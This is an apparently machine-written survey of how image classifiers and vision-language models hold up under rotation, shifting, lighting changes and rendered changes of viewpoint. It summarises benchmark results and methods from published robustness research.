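# Robustness of image classifiers to changes of viewpoint, lighting and rotation

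## Semantic perturbations and how they differ from pixel noise

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Its robustness is the degree to which its labels stay correct when the picture changes in ways that should not matter. Many of these changes happen in ordinary photography, when the camera moves, the object turns, the lighting changes or the picture comes out tilted. People barely notice them, but a classifier that labels one photograph correctly can mislabel the next. Researchers have spent about a decade measuring how often this happens and looking for remedies.

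Modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For an image x, the network f assigns each label a probability, and its answer is the most probable label. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, L(f(x), y), which is small when the correct label y gets a high probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

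Three datasets come up often. MNIST contains handwritten digits at 28×28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour images in ten categories, such as airplanes and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains larger photographs in a thousand categories. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, applying the same pattern detectors at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should contribute to the processing of every other. CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM) that OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on images paired with their captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with written labels and picking the closest.

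### From scene to picture

In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) write an image as x = R(θ), where θ describes the scene (the pose, colour and material of the objects, the camera position, the light, the weather and the background) and R is the process that turns this description into pixels, whether a graphics program, a simulator or a real camera. A semantic perturbation changes part of θ without changing the correct label. The few numbers that specify the change, such as an angle or the direction of a light, are the perturbation parameters. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses a strict version of this set-up that holds the object's shape and class constant and varies only the scene parameters, so any change in the classifier's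 score must come from them.

Jain and colleagues then define semantic robustness to mean that if θ and θ′ are close, the classifier's outputs on R(θ) and R(θ′) should be close or identical. This definition depends on what "close" means for θ and θ′. In a footnote, they concede that it is unclear whether one function can measure distance in such a mixed space, since it would also have to approximate human perception. For example, ten degrees of camera movement and a change from sun to rain have no common unit. It is also unclear what "adding" a perturbation to a background means.

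Some perturbations can be computed without θ. When a flat picture is turned by twenty degrees (in-plane rotation), the angle determines where each pixel goes. Shifts and changes in overall brightness work the same way. Such a change is a function of the picture and a parameter, t(x; φ). It can still be expressed in the scene description. For example, the tool in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021), which lets users move a camera around a 3D model, simulates image rotation by rolling the camera about its own axis.

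Moving the camera around an object brings surfaces into view that the first picture did not record. For example, a photograph of a mug and a photograph of a life-size print of that mug could match pixel for pixel, but from the side, one camera would record a mug and the other a sheet of paper. No function of the first picture alone could produce both side views. Changing the direction of the light raises the same problem, because shading depends on how each surface tilts towards the lamp and shadows depend on what blocks its light. Computing the new picture therefore also requires the shape of the scene, or a good guess at it.

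A middle group of changes do not move the camera but depend on what the picture contains. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of recolouring dogs' fur, which requires a different edit for each photograph, and mentions a purpose-built renderer as an interesting but expensive way to make such edits. *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) similarly separates rotation, scaling and shifting, which have an explicit formula, from changes such as a wider smile or a new hair colour, which do not. Without a formula, someone has to write or learn an image formation model to stand in for R.

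### Invariance is not correctness

From here on, let f(x) stand for the label itself. A classifier is invariant to a transformation t if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x. Invariance does not guarantee that the label is correct. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is invariant to every transformation, and a classifier can be invariant to viewpoint and still label a husky "wolf" from every angle.

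A classifier can also be wrong because it is invariant to a change that matters. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) formally defined this failure as one in which the true label changes but the network's output stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues built examples on MNIST, including a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. They also tested a network with a robustness proof. For 87% of the test digits, the proof guaranteed that the network would keep the original label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 of the full range from black to white. Within that limit, they altered digits by hand until people read most of them as different digits. The network's labels matched the human labels on 12% of these images, which is about chance, and on 60% of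 a set made by an algorithm. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed a constant label over a region where the correct label changes.

It is less certain how far this carries over to photographs. A limit of 0.4 is very large, and Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had made networks robust to perturbations of that size. They expect the same trade-off on harder tasks once networks become strongly robust on them.

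### Four accuracies and a training objective

Let Φ be the allowed set of perturbation parameters, with "no change" among them. Four measures differ in what a test image must pass to count as correct:

- Natural accuracy: the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly.
- Random accuracy: it labels one altered copy correctly, with φ drawn at random from Φ.
- Worst-case accuracy: it labels the copy correctly for every φ in Φ or, in practice, for the worst φ that a stated search finds.
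- Certified accuracy: a proof shows that the label is correct for every φ in Φ (with a stated confidence, if the proof relies on sampling).

Worst-case accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy, because the unaltered image is one of the cases. The gap between them is the share of images that the classifier gets right when unaltered but wrong after some allowed change. For a perfectly invariant classifier, the gap is zero. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested a standard convolutional network on ImageNet with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture. Natural accuracy was 76.0%, random accuracy was 63.4%, and worst-case accuracy, found by searching a grid of angles and shifts, was 31.4%. The network therefore got roughly 45% of the test images right when unaltered but wrong for at least one combination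 of angle and shift on the grid.

A search can miss a change that causes an error, so the worst-case accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true one. A proof gives a lower bound, often a very low one, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out for pixel perturbations in *RobustBench* (2020).

The same worst case can go into training. Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss on the training images small. The robust version, which Engstrom and colleagues adapt from earlier work on pixel perturbations, is a min-max problem:

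min over w of E [ max over φ in Φ of L( f(t(x; φ); w), y ) ]

Here E is the average over training images x with their labels y, and f(·; w) is the network with weights w. Training finds the allowed change to each image that gives the current network the highest loss, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those worst versions, and repeats. For changes that need the scene, R(θ′) replaces t(x; φ). Replacing the inner maximum with an average over random φ gives plain data augmentation, which is meant to improve random accuracy. The inner problem usually can't be solved exactly, so Engstrom and colleagues use worst-of-10, which draws ten random perturbations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

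### Why pixel norms do not cover these changes

Most research on robust classifiers has instead defined the allowed set by how much the pixel values may change. The ℓ0 distance between two pictures is the number of values that differ, the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. A pixel-norm perturbation is any change that keeps one of these distances within a limit ε. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, about half of those because other papers had done so.

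The budgets are small. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, allows an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, so each value in an ImageNet image may change by up to four steps. This setting is still in use, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard at 4/255. Even changes this small are hard to withstand. One of the stronger models listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) labels 75.0% of clean images correctly, but 53.6% at the 4/255 budget under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

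If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, shifting it by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. Each value changes by 255 steps, about 64 times the ImageNet budget, but the row still looks like the same fine stripes. Real pictures are less extreme, but shifting any sharp edge also causes large changes in the pixels next to it.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured how much two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, changed when Engstrom and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted them. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture had changed. The ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a maximum of 1, and the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.8, compared with a RobustBench budget of 0.5. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity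 and Spatial Perturbations*, scaled, rotated and shifted the entire CIFAR-10 test set and found that no altered picture fell within the usual pixel budgets of its original. A suitable distance would stay close to zero when a digit shifts a pixel or two sideways, but the distances that *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots for an MNIST digit do not.

The evidence suggests that training against pixel noise does little to protect classifiers from semantic perturbations. Rowe and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. It kept 56.6% accuracy under a gradient-based pixel attack that reduced an ordinary network to zero, but only 18.5% against the worst of 300 small rotations and shifts, less than the ordinary network's 25.9%. Hosseini and Poovendran found a similar weakness to colour changes in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. They shifted hue and saturation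 uniformly across each image, with up to 1,000 random tries per image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 5.7% for a standard network and from 87.3% to 8.4% for one trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations.

Part of the explanation is that the two sets of perturbations have different shapes. An ℓ∞ budget lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change independently, but only slightly. Rotation and shift together have only three parameters, but they move the image a long way in pixel space. The two sets hardly overlap, so there is no obvious reason why a classifier that is robust to one should be robust to the other. The pixel norm is still useful. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient, which seems right, since no one wants a classifier whose prediction can be changed by four steps of noise.

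### When the change alters the label

A pixel perturbation within a budget of 4/255 almost certainly leaves the correct label unchanged, but a semantic perturbation can change it, so somebody has to check. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a mug with its handle hidden behind it could be a tumbler. Hosseini and Poovendran can shift hue freely because airplanes and cats keep the same label in any colour, but in a dataset with lemons and limes the same shift could change the correct label.

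People still have to choose the allowed set case by case. A distance measure could replace this judgement if it always put pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone who had one could label a new picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example. Engstrom and colleagues limit rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to a tenth of the picture to keep the altered images visually similar to the originals. Hosseini and Poovendran object that rotated pictures may still look unnatural because of their black borders and tilted objects.

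The choice affects the reported numbers, because worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay level as Φ grows. It also obscures a disagreement about where the label comes from. In the scene description, the label belongs to the object, so a mug is labelled "mug" from any camera position. Hosseini and Poovendran instead use the label a person would give the image, as do Tramèr and colleagues, who add a category for images that nobody could label. The two conventions agree on most views but differ when the feature that identifies the object is out of sight. A search for the worst viewpoint tends to find such views, so an image counted as a classifier failure may be one that a person would also get wrong.

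## Rotating and shifting a picture

Rotating a picture by a few degrees or shifting it by a few pixels rarely puts its label in doubt, because the new picture shows nearly everything the old one did. Making either change also requires no knowledge of the scene. Rotation and translation (the usual word for a shift) are therefore the easiest semantic perturbations to study exactly, and ordinary networks handle them surprisingly badly.

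Engstrom and colleagues describe the change with three numbers, an angle θ and two shifts, δu and δv. If the centre of the picture is the point (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to (u′, v′), where

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

For example, rotating a picture by 30 degrees and then shifting it 24 pixels to the right moves a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre from (100, 0) to about (110.6, 50), since the cosine of 30 degrees is about 0.866 and the sine is 0.5. New positions rarely fall exactly on the pixel grid, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels (bilinear interpolation). It fills the areas left empty by the move with black.

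As before, rotations are limited to 30 degrees either way and shifts to about a tenth of the picture, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet.

### Three searches for the worst setting

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways to look for the setting that harms the network most:

- Gradient search starts from random values of the three parameters and repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It took 200 steps, with a step size of 1% of the parameter range.
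- Grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings.
- Worst-of-10 makes the same ten random draws as in training, but uses them as a test.

An exhaustive grid is feasible only because there are three parameters. A grid with even two options for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would have 2^3072 combinations.

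The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) of networks with ordinary training and no defence, as Engstrom and colleagues measured it.

| Test | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 76.0 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| One random setting | 63.4 | 60.9 | 94.2 |
| Gradient search | 63.1 | 62.7 | 79.8 |
| Worst-of-10 | 47.8 | 20.1 | 73.3 |
| Grid of 775 settings | 31.4 | 2.8 | 26.0 |

On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random rotation and shift. On CIFAR-10, they lowered it slightly less than a single random one did. Trying ten random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more than gradient search on all three datasets, and grid search lowered it much further. Testing the ImageNet network with gradient search alone would have given a worst-case accuracy twice as high as the one grid search found.

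By contrast, gradient methods reliably find something close to the worst case for pixel-norm perturbations. To explain the difference, Engstrom and colleagues plotted how the loss for individual images varied with the angle and the sideways shift. The surface is non-concave, meaning that it has many separate peaks, and many of them are low. A gradient search climbs a nearby peak and stops there, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles at which an ImageNet network misclassifies an image also fall into separate ranges, so a network could misclassify it at 8 degrees, classify it correctly at 12 and misclassify it again at 20.

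Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of parameters makes the problem worse. That seems plausible, because a search over thousands of pixel values that gets stuck in one direction can usually continue in another, while a search over rotations and shifts has only three directions to try.

Rotation lowers accuracy more than shifting does. On ImageNet, the grid reduced accuracy to 45.0% with rotations alone and 60.4% with shifts alone. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 24.7% and 66.2%. On MNIST, the combination matters most. Shifts alone lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points and rotations alone by 28.3, but together they lowered it by 73.3. Even if no digit failed both of the separate tests, these would account for only 38 of the 73 points, so at least 35% of the digits fail only when rotated and shifted at once.

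Cropping can't explain most of the loss in accuracy, even though turning a picture inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners and shifting it cuts off an edge. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing every image on a larger black canvas, so that no part of it could leave the frame, and retraining the networks on these padded images. Grid accuracy on ImageNet fell to 15.4%, about half of what it was with cropping, while on CIFAR-10 it rose, but only to 6.6%.

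Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling the empty areas with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. Networks trained with one kind of filling lost a significant amount of accuracy on the other, so some of the reported drop may come from the unfamiliar edges around the picture. Hosseini and Poovendran raised a similar objection about black borders.

### From random tries to the worst case

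The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks have nearly the same random accuracy, 63.4% and 60.9%, but very different grid accuracies, 31.4% and 2.8%. What connects the two measures is the share of settings that fool the network on a given image. Call this share p. A single random try misses all the harmful settings with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one try succeeds is therefore

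1 − (1 − p)^k

If 20% of the settings fool the network, ten random tries find one 89% of the time. If only 1% do, ten tries find one about 10% of the time, and it takes about 300 tries to reach 95%. If exactly one of the 775 grid settings fools the network, ten random draws hit it about 1.3% of the time, but the grid search always finds it.

Over a whole test set, random accuracy is the average of 1 − p, worst-of-k accuracy is the average of (1 − p)^k, and worst-case accuracy is the share of images for which p is zero. On ImageNet, random accuracy is 63.4%, so p averages about 0.37. If every image had this same p, worst-of-10 accuracy would be 0.634^10, or about 1%. It was 47.8%, so the failures must be concentrated on some of the images. Many images almost never fail, while others fail at most settings, including the quarter of the test set that the network gets wrong even unaltered.

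On CIFAR-10, the network misclassifies almost every image under some rotation or shift. It classifies about 17% of the test images correctly in all ten random tries but gets them wrong somewhere on the grid, so p is probably small for most of these. Engstrom and colleagues counted the grid settings that caused errors for each image and found a similar mixture. Most images had few such settings, but a substantial minority were misclassified on a fifth of the grid or more. On MNIST, this minority was about 10% of the digits that the network normally gets right.

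Which measure matters depends on the use. For somebody who takes one photograph with a slightly tilted phone, the relevant measure is roughly the random accuracy. Worst-of-k with a large k applies to somebody who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter and can keep uploading tilted copies. That person doesn't need access to the network's weights, since random tries and the grid use only its outputs.

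### The smallest change that alters the label

A fixed limit such as 30 degrees is somewhat arbitrary, and it hides how early a network fails. An older approach sets no limit and looks for the smallest transformation that changes the label. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, define the invariance score of a classifier f on an image I as

Δ(I; f) = min over τ of d(e, τ) / ‖I‖, subject to f(I_τ) ≠ f(I)

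Here τ is a transformation, I_τ is the transformed image, e is the transformation that changes nothing, d is a distance between transformations, and ‖I‖ is the ℓ2 length of the image. The classifier's score is the average over many images, and a higher score means more invariance.

Defining d is difficult because degrees and pixels have no common unit. Fawzi and Frossard therefore measure both rotations and shifts by how much they change the picture. They transform the picture gradually and add up the small ℓ2 changes along the way. The smallest total over all routes is the geodesic distance, which is like the length of a road over a hill rather than a tunnel through it. The plain ℓ2 distance between the original and transformed pictures is unsuitable because it stops growing once a shape no longer overlaps its old position. A thin bar that moves down slightly can then have the same ℓ2 distance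 from the original as one that turns and travels across the frame.

The algorithm finds the minimum by laying a grid over the transformations and working outwards from "no change" in order of increasing distance. It classifies each transformed image and stops at the first new label. This gives the nearest transformation that changes the label, up to the coarseness of the grid and some approximation in the distances. The grid steps were half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotations and 0.1 for changes of scale. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which is tolerable for the six or fewer that Fawzi and Frossard had in mind.

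They found that convolutional networks were much more invariant than support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and that deeper convolutional networks were more invariant than shallower ones. Classifiers with similar accuracy could have quite different invariance scores. On natural images, combinations of slight rotation, shift and scaling were enough to change the labels that standard convolutional networks assigned. Engstrom and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this work was the first to show that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

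The score depends on whether the new label matches the old one, not on whether either is correct, so a classifier that labels everything "dog" would have an unbounded score. The score is therefore informative only alongside natural accuracy.

In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) kept the definition but replaced the outward sweep with ManiFool, a faster search that follows gradients towards a change of label. Any transformation it finds gives only an upper bound on the true minimum, since a smaller one may also change the label. They also measured how often random transformations at a given geodesic distance cause errors, the counterpart of random accuracy.

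Engstrom and colleagues object that, on such a bumpy loss surface, nobody knows how close a gradient method comes to the answer exhaustive search would give. They add that a geodesic distance is harder to interpret than an angle and a number of pixels. Both objections seem fair, although limits in degrees and pixels have a weakness too, since someone has to choose by hand how much rotation counts as equal to a given shift.

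### Shifts of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2019), in *Why Do Deep Convolutional Networks Generalize So Poorly to Small Image Transformations?*, showed that moving a picture by a single pixel could change the label given by the convolutional networks they tested, even though such networks apply the same filters at every position. They trace this to subsampling, in which a network keeps only some of the values that a layer has computed, usually every second one in each direction, to reduce computation.

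Suppose that a filter produces the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping every second value, starting with the first, gives 0, 0, 0. If the picture moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same step gives 1, 1, 1. The later layers then receive completely different inputs, although the pattern looks the same. A shift of two pixels does not cause this problem, because the kept values only move by one place.

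The effect compounds with each subsampling step. ResNet-50, which Engstrom and colleagues tested on ImageNet, halves the resolution five times. Ignoring the picture's borders, only shifts by a multiple of 2^5 = 32 pixels in each direction are certain to leave the network's final features unchanged apart from their position. That is one in 32 × 32 = 1,024 of the possible whole-pixel shifts.

Signal engineers have long known to blur a signal before subsampling it, because widely spaced samples represent it faithfully only if it contains no detail finer than the spacing can capture. Most convolutional networks skip the blur, and adding it back is a change to network architecture. Azulay and Weiss also found that training on shifted copies doesn't fully solve the problem, because the networks become invariant only for pictures that closely resemble the training images.

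Given this finding, trying every whole-pixel shift could well lower the grid accuracy of 60.4% on ImageNet under shifts alone. The grid's five shifts between −24 and 24 pixels are 12 pixels apart, so it contains no one-pixel shifts, and the 60.4% is an upper bound.

### Vision-language models

These experiments used networks from 2019 or earlier. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), Saxena, Suglia and Minervini tested 11 open-weight VLMs from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They altered the images in 42 ways at three strengths each and added seven changes with no strength setting, such as flips, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on the picture, and from MMMU-Pro, which depend more on subject knowledge and reasoning. The averages here cover nine of the models because the paper reports the two "thinking" variants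 separately.

On unaltered images, the nine models answered 85% to 91% of the MMBench questions correctly. Removing the picture altogether cost 46.7 percentage points on average, which gives a scale for the other losses:

- A vertical flip, which mirrors the picture top to bottom, cost 10.3 points, and a horizontal flip cost 6.9.
- Elastic warping, which stretches the picture unevenly like a rubber sheet, cost between 23 and 29 points at its strongest, depending on the model.
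- Upsampling, which enlarges the picture by interpolation, cost between 26 and 34 points at a factor of six.
- Darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness cost 1.6 points on average, according to Saxena and colleagues.

The average of 1.6 points for brightness is probably too low, because the breakdown by model family gives 4.0 points for the three Qwen models, which were among the more robust in the test. Even at 4 points, near-darkness did less harm than a flip.

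They also rotated the pictures by 5, 15 and 30 degrees, but they don't report the average loss for plain rotation on MMBench. Only three of the 42 graded changes (upsampling, elastic warping and a zoom blur) did more harm at full strength than a vertical flip, so a 30-degree rotation must have lowered scores by no more than 10.3 points on average. Random rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered the score of Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network by about 8 points, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

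None of these results measure worst-case accuracy in the sense used here. The "worst-case drop" that Saxena and colleagues report is the largest average loss under any one setting. Nobody has searched for the worst angle for each picture with the newer networks, although that search turned a moderate loss into a very large one for the older networks.

Saxena and colleagues also kept the questions and answer key unchanged for the flipped pictures, and they report no check of whether the answers were still right. Some answers must have changed, because MMBench includes questions about where objects are in the picture and relative to each other. After a horizontal flip, a dog to the left of a bench is to its right, so a model that describes the new picture correctly is marked wrong. For such questions a flip isn't a semantic perturbation, so the losses of 10.3 and 6.9 points overstate the models'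 failures by an unknown amount. A flip also mirrors any writing in the picture, which makes it harder for people to read too. Elastic warping doesn't swap left and right, so its much larger losses are better evidence of a real weakness.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from the way vision transformers cut a picture into patches. Warping and resampling disturb the fine structure inside each patch, while a change of brightness leaves it in place. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the result for a mild "glass blur", which distorts fine detail as frosted glass would. The blur caused a drop of 8.1 points even though the picture looked almost untouched.

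### CLIP and DINOv2

Many VLMs use a separate image model, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six such models from two families, CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. They applied nine everyday changes, including compression, brightness, noise and blur. They didn't test rotation or shifting, and the closest change they tested was a form of elastic distortion.

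Their main measure reverses the approach of Manitest. It takes all altered versions of a picture, computes their embeddings and finds the radius of the smallest ball that contains them. A radius of 0 means the changes had no effect on the embedding, and 1 is the maximum. Computing the radius requires no labels, and the radius predicted accuracy well, with accuracy falling roughly linearly as the radius grew.

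The accuracy of a CLIP model that classified ImageNet pictures from written labels fell from 68.4% to 66.3% under brightness changes, 63.5% under elastic distortion and 59.0% under glass blur. The accuracy of a larger DINOv2 model, with a simple classifier trained on top of it, fell from 86.6% to 85.7%, 85.0% and 82.9% respectively. The losses under elastic distortion, 4.9 and 1.6 points, are far below the 23 to 29 points that Saxena and colleagues found for elastic warping, but their figures are for the strongest setting, while these average over a range of strengths. In both studies, spatial distortion reduced accuracy more than a change of brightness did.

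Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model was more stable. Within CLIP, vision transformers were more stable than convolutional networks of similar size.

### Can a model tell that a picture is turned?

A model might cope with a rotated picture by recognizing the angle and allowing for it. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether VLMs can recognize the angle. They rotated photographs counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked the models to choose the angle from those four options, so guessing would score 25%. They left out pictures that look much the same at every rotation, such as a table photographed from above.

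On a set of 50 photographs, people chose correctly 97% to 99% of the time at every angle. GPT-5 recognised every upright picture and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% of those turned by 90 degrees and 59% of those turned by 270. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50% at 90 degrees and 40% at 270. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may score differently.

The models mostly confused the two sideways positions with each other. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a picture had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 pictures turned counter-clockwise and 259 of the 300 turned clockwise, so its answers carried almost no information about the direction. Extra training on 1,000 images raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%, but its accuracy on the two sideways positions kept fluctuating, with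 one rising as the other fell.

Niu and colleagues got better results with a workaround. They turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked for the angle each time, subtracted the added turn and took the majority answer. GPT-4o then scored between 80% and 88% at every angle. The method needs four queries per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

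Poor scores on RotBench don't show that the models mislabel turned objects. A perfectly invariant classifier would recognise every turned object and still score 25%, because it would have discarded the angle.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested separately whether VLMs can read a rotated picture and whether they can predict what it will read after rotation. They made images of short strings that remain readable upside down, the way 61 becomes 19. Seven of the nine VLMs they tested read both versions correctly at least 89% of the time. When shown only the original and asked what it would read after a half turn, the best model was right 6.1% of the time. The models also failed when given the strings as text instead of pictures, so the difficulty seems to lie in carrying out the rotation and not only in vision.

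The high reading scores are weak evidence of robustness, because 61 turned upside down is an upright 19. A second set of 68 pictures and drawings, whose meaning changes when they are turned, is somewhat more informative. All nine models scored 12 to 19 percentage points lower on the turned versions than on the originals. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the set is small and the second meaning may be inherently harder to spot.

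## Searching viewpoints and lighting in a rendered scene

Researchers use a renderer to test how a classifier responds when an object turns or a light moves. The renderer R, the kind of program that draws the pictures in a video game, converts a scene description θ into pixels. For example, a researcher can place a virtual school bus in front of a virtual camera, turn the bus a few degrees at a time, and look for the angle at which the classifier stops labeling it "school bus".

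### From triangles to pixels

A 3D model is usually a mesh, which is a surface of flat triangles that meet at points called vertices. A texture, an image wrapped around the mesh, gives it colour. The scene also needs a camera, one or more lights and a background. To change the object's pose, the renderer multiplies the position v of every vertex by three rotation matrices and adds a shift T:

v′ = T + R_y R_p R_r v

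The matrices represent yaw (a car turning a corner), pitch (its nose rising or dipping) and roll (the car tipping onto its side). A pose has six parameters (three angles and three distances), twice as many as are needed to rotate and shift a flat picture.

For each pixel, the renderer then finds the nearest triangle along the line of sight and works out how much light that spot sends to the camera. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, use a simple version of this calculation:

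brightness = ρ ∫ u(ω) max(ω · n, 0) dω

Here ρ is the colour of the surface, n is the direction it faces, u(ω) is the light arriving from direction ω, and the integral sums over all directions. ω · n is the cosine of the angle between the light and n. A distant lamp directly above a table therefore lights it fully, the same lamp 60 degrees from the vertical lights it half as strongly, and a lamp below the tabletop doesn't light it at all. The formula assumes matt surfaces, distant lights and light that bounces only once, so the pictures have no reflections or shadows.

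### Why outlines make gradients hard

The simplest search is worst-of-k, applied to random poses. A second approach estimates a gradient by finite differences. It nudges one parameter w up and down by a tiny amount and compares the losses:

∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h

This works with any renderer, but it takes two pictures per parameter at every step. A differentiable renderer avoids that cost by computing the gradient directly with the chain rule:

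∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

Pixel attacks already use the factor ∂L/∂x, the effect of each pixel on the loss. The difficulty is in the factor ∂x/∂θ, the effect of the scene on each pixel. For example, a pixel just outside the edge of a red bus in front of a grey wall stays grey as the bus slides towards it, then switches to red when the edge crosses it. The derivative is zero before and after the switch and doesn't exist at the switch, so the gradient captures none of the outline's movement.

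A renderer by Kato and colleagues replaces the sudden switch with a gradual change of colour, which gives a usable but approximate gradient. Liu, Tao and colleagues instead ignore changes in what is visible, because they move the surface only very slightly. This is reasonable for small dents, but it rules out turning the whole object.

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared the three kinds of search on the task of finding a pose that made a classifier give one particular wrong label. Random search succeeded in 78% of trials, finite differences in 92% and the gradients from Kato's renderer in 32%. The last figure isn't strictly comparable, because the two renderers differed in lighting and surface detail, but Alcorn and colleagues also describe those gradients as surprisingly noisy. The ordinary renderer was several orders of magnitude faster.

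Gradient search did badly on flat rotations and shifts, but finite differences succeeded here, probably because of the starting point. Each run began from the best of 300 random poses, so it probably started near a high peak of the loss and only had to reach the top.

### Strange poses of familiar objects

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic. Twenty were vehicles, and the other 10 were objects that might appear in a street, such as a traffic light and an umbrella. Their main target was Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google with 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet. The network correctly classified 83.23% of ordinary views of the 3D models. There were 36 such views of each model, taken by turning it in steps of 30 degrees at three distances.

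They then drew poses at random, with all three angles unrestricted and the object's centre anywhere in the frame, near or far. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy for the median object varied by only 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark lighting, though it was already too low to fall much further.

The 3.09% depends heavily on which poses are allowed. When every angle is equally likely, only about one pose in 18 leaves a vehicle within 30 degrees of upright in both pitch and roll. A network that recognised upright vehicles perfectly and no others would therefore score about 6%. The figure shows that the network recognises objects from a narrow range of views, but not how often the network would fail on a normal road.

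Alcorn and colleagues addressed that question more directly in a second experiment. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network had classified correctly and resampled one parameter at a time, 100 times each. The table gives medians for the share of resampled poses that the network misclassified and for the smallest change that caused an error.

| Parameter | Errors after redrawing | Smallest harmful change |
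|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% in apparent size |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

A turn of 8 to 10 degrees was enough to make the network misclassify the object. A finer search would probably find smaller turns that do the same, since 100 random draws from a full circle lie 3.6 degrees apart on average. But the search started from any pose the network classified correctly, and many of these may already have been close to failure. A bus seen squarely from the front might have to turn further before the network misclassified it.

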